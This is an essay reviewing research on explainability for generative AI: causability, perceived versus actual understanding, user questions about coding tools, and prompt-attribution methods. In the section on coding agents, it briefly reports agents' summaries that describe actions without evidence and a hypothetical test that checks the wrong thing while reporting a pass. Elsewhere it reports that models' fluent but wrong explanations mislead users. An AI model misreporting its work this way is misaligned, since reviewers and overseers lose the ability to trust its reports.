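Smacchia's preliminary study, *Explainability in Generative AI: How User Understanding Shapes Trust and Self-Efficacy* (2025), applies causability to generative tools, using data from professionals who work with them. Smacchia examines whether intelligible and stable explanations increase causability, and whether causability then affects trust and people's confidence in their ability to use the tool. Shin's order is the reverse, with causability before the features of the explanation. Smacchia uses structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly measures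 are connected along paths the researcher has drawn in advance. Such a model can often fit the same data with an arrow pointing either way, so it is unlikely to settle which order is right.

The two orders may suit different jobs. A designer choosing what to explain can sensibly start with what users can understand. Someone judging a finished explanation has to present it to people first and then find out what they understood.

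### The counterfactual version

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) keep Holzinger's definition and argue that counterfactual explanations could meet it. But they reviewed the algorithms that produce such explanations for any model and concluded that the algorithms had no basis in a theory of causes. The algorithms may therefore pick up spurious correlations and, in their view, can't give a decision-maker causability.

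This criticism is too harsh if a loan applicant only wants to know what the lender's model would do. It makes more sense once the applicant acts on the advice. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, which may be another field on the form. An algorithm that changes one field and keeps the rest fixed doesn't account for this, so the applicant could be refused again despite the higher income.

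A counterfactual about the prime function's code avoids that difficulty. If the function tested every number from 2 up to the input for divisors and counted the primes, it would print 4 for an input of 10. The programmer can make exactly this change and run the code. A counterfactual about the prompt is less tidy, because adding "how many" may also change the variable names or whether the function prints or returns its answer.

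A counterfactual can also help users fix a result without helping them understand it much. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals show what to change to get a different result rather than why the current one occurred. A programmer who learns that "how many" would have helped can write a better request but may still not know why the current function prints "Not prime" for 10.

The three accounts therefore require different things of the same programmer. Under Holzinger's account, the programmer must be able to follow the causes from the number typed to the word printed. Under Chou's, they must know what change would make the function count, and that the change really would cause this. Under Shin's, they must be able to understand the explanation they received, which should also make them more confident. Only Shin's account could be satisfied by a programmer who follows the explanation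 easily, feels confident, and still expects a 4.

### Feeling that one understands

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people whether they have understood. *Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023) gives a good idea of how reliable such answers are. Participants had to spot forged signatures with help from an AI system. They saw 20 pairs, each with a genuine signature next to one that might be forged, along with the system's verdict. Ten pairs contained a forgery, and the system was right about 16 pairs. Some participants, assigned at random, also saw a SHAP explanation that coloured pixels red if they pointed to a forgery and green if they pointed to a genuine signature. A slider adjusted how sensitive the colouring was.

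Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they could understand the system. Averaged over four questions, the ratings were 4.58 with explanations and 4.24 without, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). Hamm and colleagues then looked at the questions separately. Ratings for one of them, whether the dashboard had made its reasoning process clear, averaged 4.65 with explanations and 3.74 without (p = 0.03). The researchers used only this question for the rest of the analysis.

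They argue that this question concerns individual verdicts, which the colours explain, while the others concern the system as a whole. That is reasonable, but researchers who check several questions are more likely to get a positive result by chance. They had also excluded 27 of the 67 people in the explanation group for using the slider five times or fewer. This left 40 fairly active users to compare with 39 people who had not been selected for activity, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

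Participants who rated the reasoning as clear also trusted the system more (p = 0.004) and found it more useful (p = 0.001), but they didn't identify more signatures correctly. Providing the explanation had no detectable effect on trust, usefulness or the number of correct answers. Hamm and colleagues conclude that explainable AI leads people to find a system more useful, but their comparison of the two groups doesn't support this.

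Enjoyment was also associated with clearer reasoning, about as strongly as having an explanation was. Some participants may have liked the dashboard and given it good marks for everything. The one clear benefit of the explanations was that people who had them finished faster, as Hamm and colleagues report. Since accuracy was about the same, that counts as a gain in efficiency on Holzinger's definition.

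Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, separates perceived understanding, or how well people feel they understand a system, from objective understanding, or how accurate their picture of it is. One experiment tracked people's eyes as they read explanations from a film recommender. Some explanations gave a reason for recommending one film, some described how the system worked in general, and some did both. A combined explanation might say that the system compares films with the user's profile and that this film is a 75% fit. The combined explanations produced the highest scores on both kinds of understanding. In a second experiment, with recommended news, they also produced higher scores on both than giving no explanation did.

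This result is more favourable to questionnaires than the signature study's, because perceived and objective understanding rose together. But objective understanding improved more consistently, and Wang warns that users can feel confident without accurate knowledge, or understand correctly without realising it.

The news experiment also supports Holzinger's point about prior knowledge. People with more knowledge of AI, better skills and a more positive attitude to it learned more from the explanations, while those with less generally showed no comparable gain. An average score could therefore hide that an explanation taught almost nothing to the people who needed it most.

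People's confidence in using generative tools can differ widely from their knowledge of how the tools work. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) found this mismatch between participants' self-reported confidence and their understanding of image generators. Five participants thought the tool searches for images online and combines them, and five others thought it retrieves pictures from an existing collection. These beliefs influenced what they tried when a picture came out wrong. Some blamed only their own prompts, and one of them said the AI had "tried its best". A questionnaire that recorded only their confidence would have missed the misconceptions guiding their next attempts.

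### Whether more trust is better

Shin counts trust among the benefits of explanations, and for a news app it may well be one. But a programmer who trusts an explanation that wrongly describes the prime function as a counter is worse off than one who doubts it. The programmer needs calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Neither average trust nor the number of correct answers necessarily shows whether users can tell a system's good verdicts from its bad ones. In the signature task, a participant who accepted every verdict would get 16 of the 20 pairs right. A participant who overruled the system four times, twice correctly and twice wrongly, would get the same score. Neither could tell the good verdicts from the bad ones, although one trusted the system completely and the other didn't.

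Better understanding can also reduce trust. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 students in the UK, those who reported a better understanding of how language models work trusted ChatGPT less. The students rated their own understanding, and the survey can't show whether it lowered their trust. Still, someone who knows that a model draws each word from a set of probabilities has a good reason to check a quotation before using it. Researchers who measured success by trust would count this caution as a failure.

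Researchers often measure persuasion alongside explanation, and sometimes instead of it. *Explanation singularity of explainable artificial intelligence* (Information Matters, 2026) describes two experiments on AI-generated answers, one using medical questions and the other everyday questions. Participants saw no explanation or one of low, medium or high relevance, and reported whether they intended to adopt the information. The article argues that explanations encourage adoption only above a certain level of relevance. This could help designers avoid cluttering their products with explanations that don't help, but adopting medical information is a good outcome only if the information is correct.

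It is a mistake to treat a failure to persuade as a failure to explain. In *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*, Forstner, Starke and Trattner wrote explanations meant to interest people in topics they usually avoid, partly by addressing their distrust of the news. The explanations didn't persuade them. But a reader may understand why a system recommended an article and still not want to read it.

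Wang's results offer some evidence that explanations can raise trust by teaching people something true about the system. In an exploratory analysis, explanations improved objective understanding, which raised perceived understanding, which in turn raised trust. But trust also depended on presentation. In the film experiment, the combined explanations raised trust modestly as plain text, but the gains disappeared when Wang added illustrations. Wang compared different kinds of explanation, not true explanations with false ones, so the experiments don't show whether a false explanation would have raised trust just as much.

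### Can a false explanation score well?

Suppose the coding tool offers one of two descriptions of the prime function. The first is "Goes through the numbers below yours and keeps a running total of the primes." The second is "Divides your number by each smaller number from 2 upwards and prints 'Prime' if none divides it exactly. Does not count primes." The first description is false, but it is shorter, fits the names `count_primes` and `total`, and is what the programmer hoped to read. Users who rated the two for detail, effort and satisfaction might well prefer it. Holzinger and colleagues don't mention truth when they describe their three criteria.

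The most serious objection to causability as a standard for generative tools is that these tools can easily write explanations that are fluent but wrong. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that people normally take a good explanation as a sign that the speaker understands the subject. With language models, coherence, the right vocabulary and a confident tone may systematically mislead the people who rely on them. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment, some of the loan letters presented an applicant's strength as a weakness, which shows how this can happen with real models. Chou and colleagues themselves suggest that putting an explanation into a narrative promotes causability by making it more believable, but a false narrative can be believable too.

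In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose what they call Explanatory AI. They argue that existing methods explain how the algorithm decided, while people who have to act on a recommendation want to know why it makes sense. In their example, a system recommends a change of dose and displays SHAP values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function, but a practitioner needs the medical reasoning. They developed ten design principles from theories of explanation and from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They illustrate the principles with mock-ups, so the work does not yet show that people would understand more.

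Asking "Why does this make sense?" presupposes that it does. Anyone answering honestly about the prime function would have to reject the question. For a refused loan, Meske and colleagues imagine a report of feature importance for the regulator and a narrative for the applicant. A narrative that gave sensible reasons for refusing people like the applicant, instead of the factors the bank actually scored, would conflict with the American rule that lenders must disclose their real reasons.

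Meske and colleagues want explanations to be plausible in the user's situation but also "bound by fidelity, truthfulness, and domain validity", and they say that fluent text alone doesn't qualify as Explanatory AI. Yet they also describe their approach as "oriented towards the user's comprehension rather than the model's fidelity", and they allow explanations that don't come from a particular model's workings. It is not obvious how fidelity would limit such an explanation, or which aim should take priority when a simpler, less faithful explanation is easier to understand.

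The proposal is easier to defend where it teaches the subject. A tool could explain what a prime number is and how a program that counts primes differs from one that tests a single number, without claiming to explain why the model wrote the function. This might be what a beginner needs to spot the fault.

Holzinger could answer this objection by saying that a false explanation gives nobody causal understanding. A programmer who believes that `total` counts primes has misunderstood the function, however satisfied they are. The mapping condition also rules out the false description, because nothing in the code corresponds to a running total of primes. On this reading, the definition already excludes plausible falsehoods. The problem arises when researchers measure users' opinions of an explanation instead of their understanding, as can happen with a questionnaire such as the System Causability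 Scale.

I think that reply succeeds, but it makes causability harder to measure.

One way to test users' understanding is to have them answer the kind of "what if" questions that Holzinger wants them to be able to ask a system. A programmer who believed the false description would predict 4 for an input of 10, while one who had read the true description would predict "Not prime". The two descriptions have to imply different answers to the question. Asking whether the loop starts at 2 would not show which description a programmer believed, because readers of either one could answer correctly.

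Checking predictions is a slower way to test an explanation of why the tool wrote the function. If the explanation is that the word "user" in the request caused the result, the programmer would have to run the prompt perhaps ten times with the word and ten times without it, and count how many functions in each set test a single number. Even a wrong explanation can lead to a correct prediction, because rewording the request may help only by making it longer or clearer.

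Evaluators therefore have to check the explanation against the system as well as the user. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) separates these checks. Its cognitive dimension covers how people perceive, understand and act on an explanation, and its causal dimension covers how faithful the explanation is to the model's behaviour. A convincing story about the word "user" could score well on the first and fail the second, and averaging the two scores would hide the failure.

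## Finding out what users of a generative tool need to know

Designers of an explanation first have to find out what people want explained. An accurate account of how the word "user" shaped the prime function doesn't help a programmer who only wants to know how to word the next request. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat each need for explanation as a question a user might ask.

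### The question bank

Researchers started from existing explanation methods, including attribution and counterfactuals, and worked out which questions each could answer. They added questions about training data, output and performance, which brought the total to nine categories, and put the categories on cards. They then asked 20 people who design AI products at IBM which of the questions their users raised. When there was time, the designers also ranked the cards.

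The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The rest included questions about how a system changes over time and what other people had experienced with it. Liao and colleagues added the more general of these to their list, which they call a question bank. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that the bank has more than 50 questions, and describes a follow-up method in which designers first collect users' questions and then look up which explanation methods can answer them.

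The order matters because a method can work properly and still not tell users what they need to know. One designer of a stock management tool complained that LIME could identify a product's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell, but not whether a skinny cut would sell better. Few researchers seem to have tried the question bank with actual users, however. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found many papers that only mentioned it and a handful that used it to study what people need.

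### How the workshops ran

Sun and colleagues adapted this approach to generated code. They held nine workshops by video call with 43 people from one large technology company, mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers. Each workshop lasted a little over an hour, had three to six participants and covered one use: translating code into another programming language, completing code, or writing code from a request in plain English.

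The participants first met Alex, a fictional engineer whose team has been given an AI tool. They then saw one of Alex's tasks and the code a real model had written for it. In the completion and plain-English workshops, the task was to count primes. In the translation workshops, it was to translate a program that turns whole numbers into Roman numerals. The model's translation contained a subtle bug, which the facilitator pointed out to see how people would react. Sun and colleagues recommend examples that include a tool's real errors, since the choice of example can sway the whole discussion.

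The facilitator then asked the participants to imagine they were Alex and gave them seven minutes to write questions on sticky notes on a shared online board. The group sorted the notes into clusters, explaining their choices aloud. The facilitator picked one note to represent each cluster, and everyone cast up to three votes for the questions that most needed an answer. Participants came up with plenty of questions while writing alone, and sorting the notes together led them to ask what the others had meant.

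After the workshops, the researchers compared the questions with Liao and colleagues' bank and with an older list for software that responds to its surroundings. They created new categories for questions that fitted neither list. Two researchers separately categorized 106 questions and discussed their disagreements. In the next round they agreed on 66 of 71 items, and one of them then categorized the rest alone.

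A team that can't organise nine workshops can use methods that take less work. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compared two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey of 188 people about the personnel software at a German IT consultancy. Interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs per participant for the time spent. The survey collected the most needs overall, but many were repeats. Klünder recommends combining interviews with a survey.

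### What the participants asked

The table lists the eleven categories, starting with the one that participants asked about most often.

| Category | Example from the workshops | Closest category in the question bank |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How specific does the input need to be to get a good output? | None |
| Output | Will there be automated tests generated? | Output |
| How it works overall | How exactly does it generate code? | How |
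| Performance | How correct is the translation guaranteed to be? | Performance |
| How to get a different result | How can I get the AI to write more efficient code? | How to be that |
| Control | Can I tune the translation? | None |
| Why or why not this output | Why didn't my input work? | Why, why not |
| Training data | What data was this trained on? | Input |
| System requirements and impact | What are the hardware requirements for using the system? | None |
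| Limitations | What limits are there to the model's function? | None |
| What if | What to return if the input is invalid? | What if |

Questions about input were the most common, at about 16% of the total. Some participants wondered whether to describe a whole problem in one sentence or break it into pieces, a choice that a loan applicant filling in a fixed form doesn't have. "Why this output?", the question that most explanation methods try to answer, ranked seventh.

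An even split would have given each category about 9%, so the input questions have a modest lead. But questions about control and about getting a different result also concern how the user can steer the tool. The categories also overlap. For example, Sun and colleagues counted a question about what to specify to get a good output under input, but one about specifying the problem better under how to get a different result. Merging these two categories would have widened the lead.

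Sun and colleagues note that input, control, limitations, and system requirements and impact had not been prominent needs in the earlier work on decision systems. The studies' methods explain part of the contrast. The designers at IBM had no card about what to put into a system, because "Input" on their cards meant training data. They did have a blank card, and one designer who worked on a chatbot mentioned that explanations could suggest what to ask it. The designers often ranked "why" near the top and repeatedly ranked performance near the bottom, but they were judging priorities on their users' behalf. Sun and colleagues ranked needs by how many questions people wrote, which may not reflect importance, since someone could write three questions about input and care most about a single "why".

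Timing probably matters as well. The designers had said that people ask about data and output when they start using a system, and ask "why" after something surprises them. The workshop participants were seeing a tool for the first time, had seen only one piece of its code, and had been asked what Alex would want to know about the AI. Their answers are good evidence of what people want to know at the start, but much weaker evidence that they seldom need a "why" later.

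All the participants worked for one firm, and 40 of the 43 had worked with AI, partly because the researchers gave such people priority. The tools were also early ones, and the translation model got between 30% and 70% of its translations right, depending on the languages. The less experienced participants asked fewer questions, but they may have needed explanations just as much and not known what to ask. Any method that relies on people's questions has this weakness.

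### Four features and what people wanted changed

In the second half of each workshop, Sun and colleagues showed sketches of four explanation features and asked how to improve them.

The first was documentation, an unfinished table of facts about the model. Participants most often wanted to add examples of inputs with their outputs, and tutorials on which inputs work well. They also asked for the model's accuracy and for measures of the generated code, such as its efficiency and the time it would save them. Some wanted to know the licence terms for using the code.

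Another sketch put a wavy underline beneath lines of code the model was uncertain about. People thought this would show them where to look, but they also wanted to know why the model was uncertain and whether the likely problem was a wrong answer or a slow program. Some asked for several levels of uncertainty instead of one. Others wanted to see alternative versions, answer a question from the tool, or run the doubtful lines on the spot. One participant suggested that the tool describe the code in words, which Alex could compare with the original request. An accurate description would expose the fault in the prime function. The underline might not, because it would depend on token probabilities, and the model can assign a high probability to a standard test for a single prime.

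The attention display let users select part of the output and see which earlier words the model had given the most weight. Participants expected it to teach them to write better requests. They wanted to select whole lines or functions, edit the request as soon as they saw a problem, and see a written explanation alongside the colours. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) tested explanations organised by the grammatical structure of the code. For code completion, 78% of participants found them informative, 52% found them readable, and 53.6% agreed with the reasons given. Participants' opinions do not show whether these explanations or the attention display are faithful.

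For the last feature, the researchers showed a picture of Alex among colleagues who all used the tool, and asked what Alex would want to know about them. The 111 responses covered different stages of a project. While planning, people wanted to hear about errors their colleagues had run into. While writing code, they wanted to see similar requests they could reuse, and to know which code came from the AI. While testing, they wanted to know how others had checked its output.

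### A list for the prime function

Suppose a team runs the same exercise on the prime function. It should collect questions twice, once when the programmers first see the code and again after telling them that it never counts anything. Programmers who trust the function's name have no surprise to ask about in the first round. The second round might produce a list like this invented one, which ranks questions by how much the programmer's next step depends on the answer:

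1. What does the function do with the number I type? (output)
2. What should I write to get a function that counts? (input)
3. Which numbers has anyone tried, and what did it print? (performance)
4. Did my wording or something in the project's files lead to this? (why)
5. Can I make the tool ask me when a request has two meanings? (control)

The programmer needs the first answer to decide whether to keep the code. The second question ranks above the fourth because a programmer can reword a request without knowing what caused the fault. But if the cause was an old note in the project's files, rewording may not help, and the fourth question becomes more important. Training data is not on the list, although a lawyer worried about copied code might put it first.

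### What users of coding agents add

Users of newer tools still have some of the needs found in the workshops. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers still didn't know in advance how much detail to put in a request. One kept telling the agent to use Python even when that seemed obvious. Users also need to know a tool's limitations. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one technology company who build and use systems made of several agents. One said that products usually come with a list of what they can do but very rarely what they can't.

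Users of agents also want to know what the agent did along the way, a newer concern because the tools in the workshops only returned code. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users who wanted to see how an agent had divided up a task, which tools it had used and the state of the work at each step. They distrusted agents' own summaries, which often described actions without evidence. When a run failed, the log might show a failed command but not the earlier step that had caused it. They also wanted to correct one step without starting again. Yan and colleagues were designing a tool to meet these needs, which may have influenced what they looked for. But the practitioners in *XAgen* (2025) similarly wanted to see the overall flow of work between agents and find out which agent had caused a failure.

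People who want a record don't necessarily read it. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked through its reasoning, perhaps because they gave it small tasks. Afterwards, many assumed that it had followed the agreed plan and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Most participants in Yan and colleagues' study also waited until the end to review the work. A short record with answers to particular questions would suit these habits better than a complete log.

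In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) work out what such a record could contain. They list eleven things that code reviewers need to know, seven from an earlier analysis of 900 review discussions and four that they consider pressing when an agent wrote the code. Of these, the record of an agent's steps fully establishes only which agent, model and prompt produced the change. It offers partial evidence on most of the others. For example, abandoned edits show which alternatives the agent tried.

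Estes and colleagues want an agent's summary to state what each test ran and whether the agent wrote it. Suppose an agent tests the prime function by entering 7 and expecting "Prime". It could truthfully report that the test passed, but a reviewer would need to see the test to realise that it had checked the wrong thing. Estes and colleagues have only planned their experiments, so it is not yet known whether such summaries would help reviewers.

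People also ask agents to explain code during ordinary work. In the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users asked about existing code or how it behaved in 18.2% of prompts, and asked for new code in 12.1%. Many of these questions may be about code that a person wrote, so the 18.2% figure doesn't measure how often users want an agent's own choices explained.

What users want can also differ from what they need. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants completed a web development task with either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that left the coding to them. The agent made their first attempts more accurate, but it harmed their understanding of the code and did not make them more accurate when they had to extend it. Participants still preferred the agent. A team that only collects questions and votes could miss this, so it should also check what people understand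 after using the tool.

### Writing tools and chatbots

The programmers in Sun and colleagues' study wanted to know which code came from the AI. This concerns writers more because the text carries their name. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes writers who accept suggestions without fully taking them in and later find that the text feels alien. Its writing tool showed suggestions in grey until the writer accepted them, and then nothing distinguished them from the writer's own words. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) argues that document-editing agents should link each request to the passages it changed. A co-author could then see why a paragraph changed.

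People who use AI for research want to know where the content came from. The 15 researchers in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) wanted to know how a tool had found its sources, determined what was relevant and put the text together. Citations alone didn't satisfy them, and some rechecked the tool's claims, which used up part of the time it was supposed to save. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), young people who were asked about mental-health chatbots similarly wanted to trace the answers.

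Other users would rather not know how a tool has been set up. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collected reasons for and against seeing a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a provider gives the model before the user types anything. Some people wanted to check for restrictions or for values that conflicted with their own. Others preferred to judge the chatbot by using it, or worried that reading about its designed persona would spoil the conversation. These differences are a good reason to make such information available without showing it to everyone.

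### How artists' needs differ

Artists also want to know what to put in and how to control the result. Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026), in *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, asked 14 creative practitioners to make illustrations with an image generator. The practitioners noticed stereotypes, recurring patterns, and details the system had added or left out without being asked. They felt disempowered, and they compromised on what they had wanted to make. Dutoit and Caramiaux suggest making prompts more transparent.

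Programmers and artists differ in what they count as a useful answer. A programmer can state what a prime-number function should print for 10, while an artist may not know which picture they want until they see it. The eight artists and hobbyists interviewed for *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* learned an unfamiliar tool mostly by trial and error. Its technical terms confused them, and one wanted very simple explanations with pictures rather than a lot of text. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) argues that an explanation is valuable to artists if it helps them get the results they want, and that they can learn by altering parts of the model and watching what happens. It accepts that they often need some theory too, such as what each setting does.

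*Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks that need one satisfactory result from tasks where people want to explore. Random variation in the output is a nuisance in the first kind but helps in the second, where people need ways to compare versions and return to earlier ones. This distinction may matter more than the user's profession. A programmer looking for ideas for test cases is exploring and will welcome ten different answers. An illustrator whose client has ordered a picture of a rabbit with a carrot will want to know how to make the tool include the carrot.

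## Explaining which parts of the prompt shaped the output

A programmer who asked for a prime counter and got a function that tests whether one number is prime will probably want to know what was wrong with the request and how to reword it. Attribution and counterfactual methods try to answer this by changing the prompt and checking how the output changes. Both kinds of method need only the prompt and the output, so they also work on closed tools.

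### Giving each word a weight

Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts the idea behind LIME to text generators and image editors. The method, called gSMILE, works as follows:

1. Make shortened versions of the prompt by leaving out different words.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and on each shortened one.
3. Measure how far each new output is from the original output.
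4. Measure how far each shortened prompt is from the original prompt, and give the closer ones more weight.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the change in the output from the words the prompt kept.
6. Read off the weight of each word and colour the prompt to match.

For text, gSMILE places words in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two texts is the least total movement that turns the words of one into the words of the other, so replacing "rain" with "drizzle" counts as a small change. For pictures, a vision model called DINOv2 first turns each image into numbers that describe its content. The formula comes from minimising

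Σⱼ wⱼ (θ₀ + θ · zⱼ − Δⱼ)², where wⱼ = exp(−(δⱼ/σ)²)

For shortened prompt j, zⱼ marks each word as kept (1) or removed (0), Δⱼ is the change in the output, and δⱼ is the change in the prompt. The result, θ, holds one weight per word plus a constant, θ₀. The setting σ controls how quickly a prompt's influence falls with distance. If σ is 1, a prompt at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2 gets 0.02.

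Dehghani tested gSMILE on three language models and three image editors, all now old. One test measured how well it ranked the words a person would consider critical above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another measured how much of the variation in the outputs the formula explained, where 1 is all of it.

| System | Output | Ranking of critical words | Fit with 32 shortened prompts | Fit with 256 |
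|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 | Text | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Claude | Text | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | Edited image | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | Edited image | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The third image editor, Diffusers-Inpaint, scored 0.44 for ranking, which is worse than guessing, and its formula explained only 13% of the variation.

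The good ranking scores measure plausibility, so a faithful explanation would score lower if it pointed to an odd word that the model really did rely on. The fit is closer to a test of faithfulness, and for the language models it fell sharply as the number of shortened prompts grew. These fit figures come from a single question, "What is the meaning of life?" Its six words can be kept or dropped in only 64 ways, so 256 shortened prompts must include many repeats. Some of the fall may come from identical prompts producing different answers, which no formula based on words can predict.

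The weights were also sensitive to trivial changes. When Dehghani added three asterisks to the end of each text prompt, the overlap between the old and new explanations was 0.62 for GPT and about 0.45 for the other two, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was higher for the image editors, at 0.85.

gSMILE also discards shortened prompts whose outputs don't differ significantly from the original. This is a questionable step, because an unchanged output is good evidence that the missing words didn't matter.

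The method is most convincing for images. In the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", "snowing" had the largest weight, and the edited pictures showed snow only when the shortened instruction kept that word. Dehghani also found that nouns and adjectives gave more consistent results than "-ing" forms or commands with "must", a finding an illustrator could use.

For the prime function, a weight would be less helpful. gSMILE would show how much removing a word such as "count" from the prompt changes the function, but the programmer wants to know whether the change is an improvement.

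### Finding words that change a chosen property

Goethals and colleagues avoid this problem by having a classifier check the output for one chosen property. Their method, the prompt-counterfactual explanation, runs the prompt several times and combines the classifier's results into one score, such as an average or the share of outputs with the property. The user sets a threshold that the score should fall below.

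If the original prompt scores above the threshold, the program hides one word at a time behind underscores and repeats the whole procedure. Any word that brings the score below the threshold when hidden is an explanation. The program then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. In symbols, it looks for a set of words E such that

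score(prompt) > threshold and score(prompt without E) < threshold,

and no smaller part of E would be enough.

One of their examples is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They ran it 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model, and most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Without "horrible", the average tone rose above neutral, so "horrible" explains the negative tone if the user cares about the average. But the model still wrote many negative stories. A user who wanted almost none would need a different explanation, and there might not be one.

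The main experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first experiment, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled the stories left, centre or right. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, each model wrote right-leaning stories in 8 out of 10 runs. Hiding "Trump" reduced this to 0 for OLMo, and hiding "to" reduced it to 1. The result for "to" may be correct, but an editor could probably do little with it.

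Goethals and colleagues then collected the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations, relative to how often they appeared in headlines. When OLMo wrote stories from 100 new headlines rich in these words, 49.8% of the stories were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. So the explanations revealed a pattern that also held for new headlines.

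The evidence from toxic text is weaker. OLMo's base rate of toxic text was 0.6%. The rate was 3.0% with new prompts built from words in the explanations, and 2.3% with prompts built from random words in the worst prompts. Results varied so much between prompts that chance could easily account for the 0.7-point gap.

If a model leans the same way whatever the headline, hiding words won't change that, and the search will find nothing. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result is informative too, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the prompt.

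### Twenty runs of three requests

A programmer can apply the same reasoning by hand. In this invented example, the programmer runs three versions of the request 20 times each. A function is correct if it prints 4 for an input of 10 and 8 for an input of 20. The last column gives the underlying success rates reasonably compatible with each result (95% intervals).

| Request | Correct functions | Share | Plausible range |
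|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Write a function that reads the user's input and counts the prime numbers." | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |
| Reworded: "Create a function that takes the user's input and counts the primes." | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Clarified: "Write a function that reads the user's input and prints how many primes there are up to that number." | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64–95% |

The clarified request is clearly better than the original. The reworded one may be no better, since its range overlaps almost completely with the original's. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 40% and 50% would require nearly 400 runs of each request.

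Suppose the programmer had run each request only once, and that the shares in the table are the true rates. The chance that the original fails and the clarified request succeeds is 0.6 × 0.85 = 51%. In 43% of cases, both succeed or both fail, and the clarification appears to make no difference. In the other 6%, the original succeeds and the clarified request fails, so the programmer would probably keep the worse request. There is also a 30% chance that the original fails and the reworded request succeeds, which would suggest that "create" works better than "write".

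Ten runs can mislead too, especially when a program tests many words. If a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and hiding any one word makes no difference, hiding each word still has about a 17% chance of producing fewer than five right-leaning stories in ten runs. The headline experiment used that threshold. On average, the program would report one or two explanations that are due to chance, if it didn't stop early. Testing each apparent explanation again would remove most of the false ones.

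### Comparing with a harmless rewording

Repeated runs account for chance, but they don't show that the particular change mattered, because the model might have responded to any change. OLMo may have done so with the headlines, since the program stopped after five explanations per headline and found 4.77 on average, nearly all of them single words.

Changing one detail of a prompt to see whether it affects the output can be misleading, as *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result doesn't by itself show gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted change with a harmless paraphrase that alters about as many tokens. When they applied this method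 to data from an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. They still found clear gender bias when a model had to infer people's occupations from their biographies.

Coding requests need the same comparison. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 attempted 38 tasks with three versions of the requirements, three times each. Its average score was 0.418 with the original requirements, 0.492 with paraphrased ones and 0.497 with clarified ones, which suggests that most of the improvement came from rewording rather than added clarity.

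In the invented example, the reworded request serves as the paraphrase. It produced two more correct functions than the original and the clarified request produced nine more, so most of the gain probably came from the clarification. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites earlier work in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions reduced success on the first attempt by 20–40%. It also argues that if small changes in wording can break a program, they can repair one, even without making the request clearer to a person.

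Goethals and colleagues included such a comparison in their third experiment, on the tone of stories. The original prompts had an average negativity score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered it to 0.28, and paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which sentences were paraphrased. In nearly a third of cases, though, the random sentence was also in the explanation, which biases the comparison against the method. In their headline experiment, they didn't test replacing other words with synonyms, so it's unclear how much of the fall to 31.4% depended on the 20 words.

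### Choosing what to measure

An explanation also depends on how the output is measured. With GPT-3.5, Dehghani's formula explained 71% of the variation when both distances used the movement of words. It explained 32% with cosine distance, a common alternative that compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Dehghani chose the first measure partly because the formula predicted it better, but that doesn't necessarily make it closer to what users care about.

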